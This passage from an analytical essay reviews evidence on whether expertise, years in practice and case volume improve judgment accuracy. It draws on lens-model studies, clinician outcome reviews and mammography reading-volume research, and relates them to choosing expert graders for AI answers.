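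Averaging all 29 ratings for each patient gave an accuracy of 0.35, which was better than the typical psychologist or the typical model but worse than the best psychologist. An employer who could identify the best judge would therefore do better with that one person than with the whole panel. A model of the average rating was no more accurate than the average itself, presumably because averaging had already cancelled most of the random error.

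Goldberg could identify the best judge only because the diagnoses were known. He also tried two signs of accuracy that don't require known diagnoses. Rs was unrelated to accuracy, and similarity to the panel's average was only partly informative. Models of the psychologists closest to the average did about as well as the average, while models of those further away did either much better or much worse. A developer who keeps only the graders who agree with the majority would avoid the worst of these judges but might also lose the best.

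### Experts and novices through the lens

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled lens-model results from 259 tasks, most of them in laboratories. The judgments correlated 0.55 with the actual outcomes on average, and linear models of the judges would have averaged 0.64. On average, the model of a judge correlated 0.80 with that judge's actual judgments (Rs), a linear model of the outcomes correlated 0.79 with the actual outcomes (Re), and the two models' predictions correlated 0.81 with each other (G). The errors of the two models had an average correlation of only 0.05 (C).

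Experts were no more accurate than novices overall. Their weights matched the task less well (G was 0.68 for experts and 0.83 for novices), but they also worked on less predictable tasks. After adjusting for predictability and C, Karelaia and Hogarth found no difference in accuracy or in G, though experts applied their own weights more consistently.

Experts' average C was 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices, so experts were apparently using valid information that the researchers' cues left out. Putting these averages into the equation gives the model an advantage over the judge of about 0.13 for novices and 0.02 for experts. This calculation is rough because the equation holds exactly for individual judges but not for averages, but it agrees with Karelaia and Hogarth's own finding that bootstrapping helps most when judges have little expertise.

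Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, left out studies in which people could learn during the task, since professionals often get little feedback at work. Accuracy averaged 0.37 for experts and 0.40 for students, or 0.47 and 0.46 after correction for measurement error. But only one study gave both groups the same tasks, so these averages can't show whether an expert would beat a student on a given case. Accuracy was lowest in psychology, at 0.22. A 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues also found low accuracy in that field, for example in predictions of violence.

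Before correction for measurement error, professionals were nearly as accurate as their models in medicine (0.40 and 0.41) and slightly more accurate in business (0.50 and 0.47). Kaufmann and colleagues argue that correction makes the models look much better, raising their average lead from 0.07 to 0.23. But they get the larger figure by subtracting the professionals' uncorrected accuracy from the models' corrected accuracy. When both are corrected, the lead is 0.17.

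How much feedback improves judgment depends on what it contains. In *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), the published version of their analysis of 249 tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth conclude that the most effective feedback explains how the cues relate to the outcome. In the 2007 version, they found no evidence that learning only the outcome of each case improved performance. If that carries over to grading, a new grader would learn more from a description of the features that mark a bad answer than from a list of past verdicts marked right or wrong.

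### What a formula cannot do alone

Professionals often supply the inputs to a formula, and their impressions can be useful when a fixed rule combines them. In 1941 Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Most of the items were clinical judgments, some as speculative as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Figures that Grove and Meehl reproduce imply that the scale was right for about 81 per cent of the 343 patients, while the psychiatric staff's overall predictions were right for about 45 per cent.

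Karelaia and Hogarth similarly found that, in tasks with more than three cues, judges were considerably more accurate when they had to find or assess the cues themselves (0.62) than when the experimenter supplied the values (0.46). The comparison is loose because the tasks differed, but it suggests that studies which supply all the cues leave out some of what professionals do well. Interviews may be an exception, since Grove and colleagues found that professionals did worse relative to the formula when the information included a clinical interview.

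Formulas also leave out rare facts that settle a case. Meehl's example was an equation that gives a professor an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday. If the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast, anyone would overrule the equation. Clinicians have often cited this example to defend their own judgment. Grove and Meehl answer that if professionals were usually right when they disagreed with a formula, they would be more accurate than the formula overall, and the studies show that they aren't.

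That argument applies to all disagreements together, and Grove and Meehl accept that deliberately overruling a formula might still improve accuracy. Suppose a clinician and a formula make 100 yes-or-no predictions and disagree on 20. In five of these, the clinician has spotted a "broken leg" and is right four times. In the other fifteen, the clinician has weighed ordinary facts inconsistently and is also right four times. The formula is then right in 12 of the 20 and the clinician in 8. Using the formula in all but the first five cases would give 15 correct predictions. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested whether professionals could overrule a formula this selectively, and they advised a high threshold for doing so.

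The developer from the opening example has no known outcomes to fit a formula to. Goldberg proposed bootstrapping for this situation because it uses only the judge's own judgments. But he needed known diagnoses to show that it worked, and the developer would have to trust that it also works for long technical answers. Kuncel and colleagues suggest letting experts set the weights instead, preferably by averaging the weights of several experts. With either method, someone must first turn each long answer into a manageable set of scored features.

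Using a formula also means assuming that new cases resemble old ones. Kuncel and colleagues think critics exaggerate this problem, because a weighted sum keeps most of its accuracy unless a weight changes from positive to negative. They know of no case in hiring where that has happened. AI outputs may be less stable, since fluent prose could be a good sign in one model's answers and a bad one in the next model's. A developer would need to recheck the weights whenever the model changed.

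A professional who is less accurate than a formula can still be much more accurate than a novice. For example, a formula might have an accuracy of 0.63, an experienced professional 0.50, and a beginner 0.30. These studies are therefore poor evidence for dropping a requirement that graders know the subject, particularly when no formula exists for the work and the realistic alternative to an expert is a less qualified person.

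### Scoring features separately

Kuncel and colleagues, summarising earlier reviews, conclude that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it. A developer could therefore ask graders to score separate features of an answer, such as whether each step follows, whether the figures match their source and whether the cited works exist, and then use a fixed rule to combine the scores into a verdict. *Xpertbench* does this with weighted checkpoints. The approach depends on experts scoring the features better than other people would, which the comparisons with formulas mostly did not test.

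A rule that fails any proof with a serious gap is just as mechanical as one that adds up points, and it suits grading proofs better. One false step may make a proof worthless however good the other steps are, but adding up points would still give it a high mark.

Separate scores would also be useful in a trial for new graders. Two applicants might both fail a sound answer, one because she mistook a valid step for an error and the other because he scored every step correctly but gave too much weight to clumsy writing. Their overall verdicts would not reveal this difference, which matters because a fixed rule for combining scores would correct only the second mistake.

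## Years in practice and the quality of clinicians' work

Medical researchers have tested the effect of experience more directly than the comparisons with formulas did, by checking whether doctors with more years in practice know more, follow current standards more closely and have fewer patients die.

Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, examined 62 evaluations from 59 articles published between 1966 and June 2004. In 32 evaluations (52 per cent), doctors with more years in practice did worse on every outcome. In another 13 (21 per cent), they did worse on some outcomes and no differently on the rest. Thirteen more found no link, and in two, performance rose at first and later fell. Only two found a clear gain. In one, older doctors were more likely to counsel patients about exercise. In the other, which covered just 22 doctors, the more experienced ones were more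 likely to carry out two of three recommended checks on patients with diabetes.

The results were worst for knowledge, where all 12 studies were negative. One surveyed 1,211 cardiologists, internists and family doctors about heart attack treatments that randomised trials had already tested. Doctors under 40 were more likely to believe in the drugs that save lives and less likely to believe in treatments that trials had discredited, such as giving lidocaine as a precaution. In a test on high blood pressure, 56 family doctors' scores correlated at −0.55 with years since graduation. Negative results were less common for testing and prevention (15 of 24 studies), for treatment (14 of 19) and for patients' health (4 of 7).

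A grader with outdated knowledge can do harm that is hard to notice. For example, a cardiologist who still believed in precautionary lidocaine would mark down an AI's answer for correctly leaving it out.

### Why later reviews found something different

Ajmi and Aase (2021), in *Physicians’ clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality*, reviewed studies from June 2004 to November 2020 and got a very different count. Of 63 evaluations, 27 (43 per cent) found that more experienced doctors did better on at least some outcomes, 22 (35 per cent) found no link, and 14 (22 per cent) found that they did worse on at least some. The pattern depended on which aspect of care the researchers had measured:

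| Aspect of care | Better with experience | No link | Worse with experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Clinical effectiveness | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Efficiency | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Timeliness | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Patients' experience of care | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Equity | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed measure | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Ajmi and Aase thought the evidence linked years in practice to only one aspect of quality: safety, which covers harms such as surgical complications. Four of the six safety studies that found this link included only surgical patients. The most thorough safety study, on childbirth, found that doctors' complication rates fell for three decades, with most of the improvement in the first. The rates fell by 0.21 per cent a year in the first decade, 0.11 per cent in the second and 0.05 per cent in the third.

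The two reviews differ partly because they measured quality and experience differently. In the earlier review, 55 of the 62 evaluations dealt with knowledge or with following standards of care, and only seven with patients' health. Most studies in the later review reported health outcomes, and Ajmi and Aase found that the two reviews disagree less when only health outcomes are compared. Ajmi and Aase also accepted the number of cases as a measure of experience, whereas Choudhry and colleagues used only years and age.

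The doctors had changed too. Many of the older doctors in the first review trained before evidence-based medicine, the practice of basing treatment on systematic research, became the norm, and most of them had probably retired by the second. Choudhry and colleagues had themselves suggested that the gap might shrink as later generations grew older.

Some studies still find that less experienced doctors do better. In *Knowledge of Medical Education on Maternal and Child Primary-Care Among Physicians*, doctors under 35 and those with less than ten years in their posts scored better than their seniors. A survey in Lahore, *Assessing Physicians’ Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices Regarding Cervical Cancer Prevention*, found that good practice, as reported by the doctors themselves, was most common among those with one to five years of experience, at 65 per cent.

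The third review, *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026), looked only at outcomes for adult patients, not at knowledge or guidelines. It covers 17 observational studies with 7.3 million people. Patients of older surgeons generally had lower mortality, although differences in deaths around the time of the operation were inconsistent and often not statistically significant. In medical care, the evidence pointed towards lower mortality with younger doctors, but it came from only three studies. Heybati and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate in ten studies, severe in six and critical in one.

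In the surgical studies, the cutoff for "older" ranged from 45 to 65. The choice of cutoff matters a good deal if surgeons do best in the middle of their careers. Suppose that, out of every 1,000 patients, 23 die under surgeons younger than 45, 20 under surgeons aged 45 to 59, and 24 under surgeons aged 60 or over, and that each group treats the same number of patients. A researcher who sets the cutoff at 45 finds 22 deaths per 1,000 for older surgeons and 23 for younger ones, so age looks like an advantage. With a cutoff of 60, the same data give 24 for older surgeons and 21.5 for younger ones, so the researcher would conclude the opposite.

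There is some evidence that performance peaks partway through a career. *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality* pooled results from multiple studies and found that mortality was 1.14 times as high under old surgeons as under middle-aged ones, and 1.02 times as high under young surgeons. The results behind the first figure varied widely between studies. *Complications after complex device implantation* found that the risk of a repeat procedure within a year of receiving an implanted heart device fell until the supervising consultant had been on the specialist register for eight to ten years, then began to rise. If risk falls and then rises with experience, the correlation between the two could be near zero even though experience matters.

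### Right diagnosis and approved treatment

Most of these studies don't measure diagnostic accuracy. A doctor can diagnose a disease correctly and then prescribe an outdated drug, or follow every guideline for a disease the patient doesn't have. Guidelines may also not suit a particular patient, and Ajmi and Aase point out that an experienced doctor who departs from one for good reason will still count as giving deficient care.

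Choudhry and colleagues group diagnosis with screening and prevention, and most studies in that category measure whether doctors order recommended tests, such as mammograms. They concede that doctors with long experience may be better at diagnosis or at handling complex cases, and that nobody had rigorously assessed this. *Can a doctor be too old to practice medicine?* similarly argues that experience can make older doctors more efficient at diagnosis by pattern recognition.

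In one study in the 2005 review, 278 psychiatrists diagnosed written cases of depression in people with physical illnesses. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 41 per cent lower for each extra ten years of age or practice. If a psychiatrist has a 75 per cent chance of being right (odds of 3 to 1), a colleague with ten more years would have about a 64 per cent chance (odds of 1.77 to 1). The older psychiatrists' choices of antidepressant were no worse, so clinicians can be less accurate at diagnosis without being worse at choosing treatment.

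That is a steep decline, but the "correct" answer was the one four national experts had agreed on, which falls short of a gold standard. Older psychiatrists may have missed depression, or they may have used an older idea of what counts as depression in someone who is physically ill. Only 53 per cent of those invited took part.

Ajmi and Aase describe two later studies closely related to diagnosis, with differing results. In the first, colleagues reviewed 829 emergency cases that had gone badly and judged whether the doctor had made an error in thinking. Doctors with at least 18 months of experience were about a third less likely to have made one. Because the study divided doctors at 18 months, the result offers some evidence about beginners but very little about whether a doctor with 25 years of experience is better than one with five.

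The second study covered 104,618 patients whom doctors examined with an endoscope for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors less than nine years out of residency, the training period after medical school, had an average detection rate 6 per cent higher than those with 27 to 51 years of practice. The detection rate is similar to sensitivity but not the same, because nobody knows how many growths each doctor missed.

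Trainees also show early gains. *Quality of care associated with number of cases seen* tested 263 doctors training in internal medicine in Japan on five written cases. Their scores rose quickly over the first 100 to 200 cases they had seen on the wards, then levelled off. Radiologists offer a better test of later experience, because researchers can compare their readings with what happened to the patient.

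### Two large studies of deaths in hospital

Choudhry and colleagues considered the study by Norcini and colleagues (2000) the strongest of the seven studies of patients' health in their 2005 review. It covered 39,007 patients with heart attacks and the 4,546 doctors who treated them. Norcini and colleagues adjusted for each patient's risk of death, the hospital's location and setting, and the doctor's specialty, board certification and number of patients. Mortality rose by 0.5 per cent for every year since the doctor had graduated.

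The estimated increase in the death rate of half a per cent a year must be relative, since half a percentage point a year would mean ten more deaths per hundred patients after twenty years. A relative increase of that size would raise a death rate of 10 per cent to about 11 per cent over twenty years. The estimate is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.27, so a 95 per cent interval runs from just below zero to about 1 per cent a year.

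*Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues, 2017) covered 736,537 admissions of patients aged 65 or over between 2011 and 2014. The 18,854 doctors were hospitalists, who specialise in looking after hospital inpatients. Work shifts determined which hospitalist a patient got, so senior doctors were unlikely to end up with the sickest people, and patients were similar across doctors of different ages.

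Within the same hospital, 10.8 per cent of patients died within 30 days if their doctor was under 40, and 11.1 per cent if the doctor was 40 to 49. The rate was 1.3 percentage points higher for patients whose doctor was 60 or over than for those whose doctor was under 40. If the doctor's age caused the difference, that would be one extra death for every 77 patients treated by the oldest group.

MDedge's *Does Physician Age Impact Elderly Patient Outcomes?* reports that the gap between older and younger doctors did not appear among those who treated many patients. Perhaps a steady flow of cases keeps a doctor's skills and knowledge fresh. Older doctors who can still carry a heavy load may also have been better to begin with, or those with few patients may spend most of their time on other work and be less familiar with the ward. Whatever the reason, patients could learn little from a doctor's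 age unless they also knew how much the doctor was practising. A developer hiring doctors as graders could reasonably ask how many patients they have treated in the past year.

### Following the same therapists

The age comparisons above are between older and younger clinicians, who differ in more than experience. *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (2016), by Simon Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, avoided this problem by following the same therapists over time. (Simon Goldberg is not the Goldberg who modelled the 29 psychologists.) The study used records from the counselling centre of a large American university, where 170 therapists saw 6,591 patients. Patients mostly went to whichever therapist had a free slot, and before each session they filled in a 45-item questionnaire about their symptoms, relationships and daily life. The outcome was the change between a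 patient's first and last scores.

Goldberg and colleagues found that therapists' results got very slightly worse on average as they gained experience, measured in either years or cases, though some therapists improved. Adjusting for how distressed patients were at the start and how many sessions they attended made no real difference to the average decline.

Fewer patients quit after one or two sessions as therapists gained experience. This may explain part of the decline in average outcomes, because the analysis included only patients who came at least three times. If an experienced therapist persuades a doubtful patient to stay, that patient is counted in the average and may well lower it.

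The records covered an average of 4.73 years per therapist, but about two and a half years or less for half of them, so the study provides little evidence about whole careers. A later replication by Germer and colleagues (2022), listed in FORRT's catalogue of repeated studies under *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, largely found no link in either direction.

The therapists did not improve even though they could see their patients' scores throughout. When a patient's score fails to improve, the therapist can't tell from it what to do differently, and Karelaia and Hogarth had found no evidence that such feedback helps.

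### Explanations for the decline, and for the gains

Outdated training is the explanation that best fits the results on knowledge. Choudhry and colleagues suggest that doctors acquire a "toolkit" in training and may not update it regularly. Doctors may find it fairly easy to add a procedure that fits what they already know, but much harder to accept a change of theory, such as the one behind less drastic surgery for early breast cancer.

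Ageing is a less convincing explanation for these results because the decline starts so early. Among 289 internists who were board-certified 5 to 15 years earlier, those certified longest ago already scored lower on examination questions, though most were presumably not yet old. Ageing is a more plausible explanation for the hospitalists over 60, but a comparison made at one point in time can't separate its effects from those of having trained in an earlier decade.

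Senior doctors might also look worse because they get harder patients. *Do older surgeons have safer hands?* cites research in which more experienced thyroid surgeons took more complicated cases. The same problem makes it hard to interpret *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture*, where 12.5 per cent of patients died whether a consultant or a trainee had operated. If consultants took the more difficult fractures, equal death rates would hide a difference in skill. But this can't explain the results of written tests, which involve no patients, and the hospitalists' shifts largely rule it out in the study by Tsugawa and colleagues. In the 2005 review, studies that allowed for differences between patients were negative about as often (71 per cent) as studies that didn't (74 per cent).

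If worse doctors tend to leave practice earlier, survivorship would improve the average results of older doctors even if nobody got better with experience. For example, if five young surgeons have a complication rate of 2 per cent and five have a rate of 6 per cent, the average is 4 per cent. If three of the worse surgeons then stop operating, the average for the remaining seven falls to about 3.1 per cent, although none of them has improved. This could explain some of the good results of older surgeons. It also makes the decline among hospitalists harder to dismiss, because survivorship would have improved their results, unless the best hospitalists tend to leave the wards for research or management.

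The first two reviews are also limited because they only tally results. A tally gives a study of 22 doctors the same weight as one of several thousand, and it ignores how large each difference was. It also favors studies that test many outcomes. With eight independent outcomes and no real effect, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will pass the usual threshold of significance.

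However, chance of that kind should produce gains about as often as losses, and Choudhry and colleagues found 45 losses and two gains. Their other worry, that researchers leave null results unpublished, can't explain such an imbalance either. The later tally is much weaker evidence. If each of the 41 evaluations that found a difference had been equally likely to show a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as 27 to 14 would occur about 6 per cent of the time.

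Years in practice and age are also poor measures of experience. Ajmi and Aase reviewed one study of 356 heart specialists and 145,247 procedures, which found lower patient mortality among specialists with more cases but no link with years since medical school. Becker's Hospital Review's *Surgeons get better with experience, study shows* describes a review of 57 studies, of which 44 linked better results to the number of cases and 11 linked them to years in practice. In *The effect of surgeon volume on outcomes after total hip arthroplasty*, patients' odds of dying within three months of a hip replacement were 1.8 times as high with surgeons who did few of them.

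Good surgeons attract more referrals, so a high case volume may be partly a result of skill. Surgery also requires manual skill as well as judgment, so evidence from surgery is an uncertain guide to how well someone will assess a written answer.

Several of the studies that Ajmi and Aase reviewed found large differences between individual doctors that neither age nor years of experience explained. An employer who hired doctors by seniority would miss those differences, whether they preferred the most or the least experienced.

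## Radiologists' case volume, years and reading accuracy

Breast screening is a fairer test of experience than most clinical work because cancer registries, which record the cancers that doctors diagnose in a region, later show which women had the disease. A radiologist looks at a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, and either clears the woman or recalls her for more tests. Researchers count a miss if a cleared woman appears in the registry within a year or so, and a false positive if a recalled woman doesn't. This standard is imperfect, since a tumour may have been invisible on the earlier image, but it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the radiologist.

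Mammography also lets researchers separate years of practice from case volume. American rules require only 960 mammograms every two years, according to Group Health Research Institute's *Time to raise how many mammograms radiologists must read?* (2011), while England's screening programme requires 5,000 a year. Over twenty years, a radiologist meeting the American minimum would read about 10,000 mammograms, while one meeting the English minimum would read 100,000. The difference could matter, given that older hospital doctors who treated many patients had no higher patient death rates than younger doctors.

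### Clinic records and test sets

Registry studies measure how accurately radiologists read mammograms at work. The weakness of these studies is that each radiologist sees different women and very few cancers. Rosenberg and Seidenwurm (2019), in *Optimizing Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, report three to five cancers per 1,000 women screened. A radiologist who reads 1,000 mammograms a year might see four cancers, and missing one of them would cut that year's sensitivity to 75 per cent.

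Test sets avoid both problems by giving every reader the same images, including many cancers. For *Association of volume and volume-independent factors with accuracy in screening mammogram interpretation* (2003), Beam, Conant and Sickles had 110 American radiologists read the mammograms of 148 women, 64 of whom had cancer. But people may read differently when nearly half the cases are cancers and a mistake can't hurt a patient. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021), a study of English screening, gives this "laboratory effect" as a reason to prefer clinic records.

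### Finding more cancers without reading better

In one American registry study, 124 radiologists read 469,512 mammograms between 1996 and 2001, and 2,402 cancers were diagnosed within a year of a mammogram. Radiologists who read more than 2,000 a year had 1.89 times the odds of catching a cancer compared with those who read 1,000 or fewer, but only 0.76 times the odds of correctly clearing a healthy woman. If a low-volume radiologist had a sensitivity of 75 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, these ratios would imply a sensitivity of 85 per cent and a specificity of 87 per cent for a high-volume radiologist. More years of reading mammograms were instead associated with lower sensitivity and higher specificity.

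Among 1,000 women, five of whom have cancer, a ten-point gain in sensitivity and a roughly three-point loss in specificity mean finding 0.5 more cancers on average and recalling about 27 more healthy women. It is also unclear whether the high-volume radiologists see more in the image or just recall women more readily.

Suppose a radiologist rates her suspicion from 1 to 5 for 1,000 women, ten of whom have cancer. The last two columns show what happens if she recalls every woman with that score or a higher one:

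| Suspicion | Women with cancer | Healthy women | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 50% | 1% |
| 4 | 3 | 70 | 80% | 8% |
| 3 | 1 | 120 | 90% | 20% |
| 2 | 1 | 290 | 100% | 49% |
| 1 | 0 | 500 | 100% | 100% |

With a threshold of 4, she finds eight cancers and recalls 80 healthy women. Then a missed cancer frightens her, and she starts recalling women with a score of 3 as well. She now finds nine cancers but recalls 200 healthy women. Her sensitivity has risen from 80 to 90 per cent, although she is no better at telling women with cancer from healthy women. The ROC curve runs through all five of these points, and the area under it is still 0.93. A colleague who found nine cancers while recalling only 80 healthy women would be more accurate, because the first radiologist can't achieve that result at any threshold.

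The American researchers ran an ROC analysis on their 124 radiologists and found no link between accuracy and either case volume or years of experience. They concluded that volume and experience might both affect the threshold for calling a mammogram positive.

A change of threshold may also explain a later result about feedback. *Effect of Radiologists’ Diagnostic Work-up Volume on Interpretive Performance* (Buist, Anderson and Smith, 2014) studied 96 American radiologists, some of whom often read the follow-up images of women they had recalled, and so learned more about whether they had been right. Those who did this more than 50 times a year had a sensitivity of 87.0 per cent and a false-positive rate of 10.3 per cent, compared with 81.1 per cent and 6.7 per cent for those who did it 25 times or fewer. Buist and colleagues took the results to support the idea that such feedback improves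 screening.

A standard measure, *d′* (d-prime), gives a rough check. It assumes that a reader's suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for women with cancer and healthy women. *d′* is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and it does not depend on where the reader sets the threshold for recall. A sensitivity of 81.1 per cent puts the threshold 0.88 standard deviations below the average for women with cancer, and a false-positive rate of 6.7 per cent puts it 1.50 above the average for healthy women, so *d′* is 2.38. For the radiologists who did the most follow-up, it is 1.13 + 1.26, or 2.39. On that assumption, the two groups could tell cancers from healthy breasts equally well. The extra cancers may still be worth the extra recalls, but a programme might find them just by asking radiologists to recall more women.

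Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008), in *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, gave 28 readers the same 200 mammograms, 30 of them from women with cancer. Readers under 45 caught 90 per cent of the cancers and correctly cleared 58 per cent of the healthy women, while older readers caught 81 per cent and cleared 68 per cent. Which group looks more accurate therefore depends on whether one counts missed cancers or false alarms.

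Practice on test cases can also shift the threshold. After reading one set of cases with immediate feedback, the radiologists in *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* caught more cancers on the next set, but their specificity and the area under their ROC curve fell.

### Higher volume and fewer false positives

Most of the later registry studies found a different benefit of volume, which was fewer false positives. In research that Group Health Research Institute describes, a team led by Diana Buist examined 783,965 screening mammograms that 120 American radiologists had read over five years. Radiologists who read more mammograms each year had fewer false positives and about the same sensitivity. A stricter threshold for recall can't alone explain this, because it would have made them miss more cancers.

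The radiologists recalled an average of 22.3 women for every cancer they found. According to the team's simulations, requiring radiologists to read at least 1,000 screening mammograms a year would spare more than 71,000 American women a needless work-up each year, and requiring at least 1,500 would spare more than 117,000.

In the study of 124 radiologists, by contrast, false positives were more common at higher volume. It isn't clear why, but part of the reason may be that the study used radiologists' own reports of how many mammograms they read.

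*Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* states that studies of everyday practice in low-volume countries have usually found fewer false positives at higher volume and no difference in sensitivity. The studies it cites include Smith-Bindman and colleagues (2005) and work by Théberge and colleagues in Quebec. Théberge's team found that radiologists who read at least 4,000 mammograms a year were 32 per cent more accurate than those who read 500 to 999, with accuracy defined as sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. That ratio can rise without any gain in skill. For the imaginary radiologist above, raising the threshold from 3 to 4 increases it from about 4.5 to about 10. But sensitivity hardly varied with volume in Quebec, so the gain there was probably real.

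The English study had the most readers of these studies, 759, who examined 6.1 million women's mammograms in three years. Those who read 2,000 cases a year recalled about 58 of every 1,000 women, and those who read 15,000 recalled about 38, but both groups found between seven and eight cancers per 1,000 women. Two people read each mammogram, and the high-volume readers also missed fewer cancers that the other reader caught (0.46 per 1,000 women compared with 0.97). The second comparison is less reliable because it depends on who the other reader was and how the centre settled disagreements. The records also left out cancers that appeared between screenings, and the high-volume readers may have missed more of those.

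A Norwegian study by Hoff and colleagues reports sensitivity for 121 radiologists across 2.3 million examinations. According to AuntMinnieEurope, sensitivity was 87 per cent at 100 readings a year, 89 per cent at 4,000 and 90 per cent at 10,000, while the false-positive rate fell from 5.3 to 4.0 to 3.6 per cent. Together, these figures imply that *d′* rises from about 2.7 to 3.1. Hoff's team put the best range at 4,000 to 10,000 readings a year.

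The upper limit on reading volume is less certain than the lower one. Cancer detection in Norway fell from 4.7 per 1,000 at 10,000 readings to 3.9 at 18,000, and *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists’ preferences* suggests that fatigue and time pressure could explain poorer results at high workloads. But few Norwegian radiologists did more than 10,000 readings, and in England detection held steady up to 15,000.

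Several studies, including one by Beam's team and a Scottish study with only 37 readers, found no statistically significant effect of volume. *A machine learning model based on readers’ characteristics to predict their performances* cites eight studies that found no link between volume and sensitivity, five that found a positive link and one that found a curved relationship. For specificity, it cites five studies with no link, five with a positive link, one with a curved relationship and one with a negative link. Small studies could easily miss an effect of the size seen in England, where the difference between reading 2,000 and 5,000 cases a year was about five recalls per 1,000 women.

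Recent test-set studies also disagree. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Experience, Breast Density and Screening Mammography* reports on 869 Australian readers, who caught more cancers the more cases they read per week. They needed to read about 100 cases a week, close to the English minimum over a full year, to catch 80 per cent of most types of cancer. In a 2026 pilot study, *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, radiologists who read up to 20 cases a week correctly cleared 74.6 per cent of normal cases, while those who read 101 to 200 cleared 58.8 per cent. A pilot on one kind of abnormality is weaker evidence than millions of clinic readings, but it suggests that a heavy caseload doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms.

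### Twenty years at low volume

Experience improves accuracy early in a radiologist's career. American researchers sorted 1.6 million mammograms by how long the radiologist had been in practice. Among radiologists without a fellowship in breast imaging (specialist training after residency), the odds of a false positive fell by 11 to 15 per cent a year for the first three years, with no loss of sensitivity. In their first year, radiologists recalled 33 women for every cancer they found. They recalled 24 with three years' experience and 19 with twenty. About two-thirds of the improvement came in the first three years, so a comparison of radiologists with ten and twenty years' experience would miss most of it.

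Beam and colleagues found that more recently trained radiologists were more accurate, with sensitivity falling by 0.76 per cent for each year since residency. The estimate is very uncertain, with a margin of error from almost nothing to 1.75 per cent. As with the hospital doctors, the difference may be due to when the radiologists trained rather than how long they have worked.

*Markers of Good Performance in Mammography Depend on Number of Annual Readings* (Reed, Rawashdeh and colleagues, 2013) may explain some of the disagreement about years of experience. In the study, 116 radiologists read 60 cases, 20 with cancer and 40 normal. They had to mark where they saw a cancer and rate their confidence, so they got no credit for flagging a cancer case but marking the wrong spot. More years of experience went with better scores across the whole group and among radiologists who read more than 5,000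 mammograms a year, but with worse scores among those who read fewer than 1,000.

*Reading volume affects mammography performance* (Yee, 2013) quotes the researchers as calling it "unfounded" to assume that years of experience can make up for a low volume of readings. However, the study compared different people at one point in time. Some older low-volume readers may once have read many more mammograms before moving to other work, and poor readers may have left the high-volume group over the years.

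AuntMinnie's *Volume trumps experience when reading mammograms* describes another comparison that fits this pattern, in which American radiologists had more years of experience than Australian ones but lower sensitivity. This adds only a little evidence, because the two countries also train radiologists and organise screening differently.

Total cases may be a better measure of experience than years. The Norwegian results by number of mammograms read in the programme are as follows, with *d′* worked out from the other two figures:

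| Mammograms read so far | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 89% | 6.7% | 2.7 |
| 20,000 | 89% | 3.6% | 3.0 |
| 100,000 | 88% | 3.2% | 3.0 |
| 180,000 | 85% | 2.3% | 3.0 |

Readers seem to become more accurate over their first 20,000 mammograms. After that they recall fewer healthy women but miss slightly more cancers, which is what would happen if they raised their threshold for recall without getting better at detecting cancer. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year reaches 20,000 in four years. At the American minimum of 480 a year, it would take more than forty years, which is longer than most careers.

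### Specialist training and job titles

In the American study of 1.6 million mammograms, specialist training seems to have replaced the early years of practice. Radiologists with a fellowship in breast imaging had no learning curve and met the desired standards in their first year. The fellowship was an informative credential, probably because it trained them in the same task they did on the job.

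Yee's *What factors affect radiologists' mammography interpretations?* describes a study by Lee and colleagues of 1,223 American radiologists. Breast specialists had 1.4 times the odds of general radiologists of reaching an acceptable level on several measures, including cancer detection. The odds ratio was 1.9 for radiologists who also read diagnostic mammograms, which investigate a symptom or an earlier abnormal result. But radiologists in western states had 1.7 times their peers' odds on three of the measures, and region is not a sensible basis for hiring. The standards were modest, such as finding at least 2.5 cancers per 1,000 women, so the study is better evidence of adequate performance than of excellence.

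Lee noticed that some traits predicted good results on one measure and poor results on another. For example, she writes in Diagnostic Imaging's *What's Behind Screening Mammography Interpretation* that long-serving breast specialists at academic centres may have high cancer detection but also high recall rates. Their threshold for recalling patients could again explain this.

A medical degree made little difference to reading accuracy in England. The 759 readers included 235 radiographers, who normally take the images but had completed an accredited course in interpreting them. Their recall and detection rates did not differ significantly from those of the consultant radiologists. Consultant radiographers, who have further training and more responsibility, found as many cancers as the radiologists but recalled more women. The study couldn't adjust for years of experience, so the comparison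 isn't exact.

### Do better readers get more cases?

As with surgeons, high volume may be a result of skill rather than its cause. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* acknowledges that its data can't settle this. It also suggests session length as a third explanation. High-volume readers tend to read in longer sessions, and there is reasonable evidence that specificity improves as a session goes on. If so, a low-volume reader could get part of the benefit by saving up a week's mammograms and reading them together.

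Buist's team partly addressed reverse causation in 2014 by comparing each year's volume with the *next* year's performance. This rules out a good year causing a heavier caseload in the same year, but consistently good radiologists could still attract more work every year. None of these studies assigned caseloads at random, which would be needed to settle whether higher volume improves accuracy.

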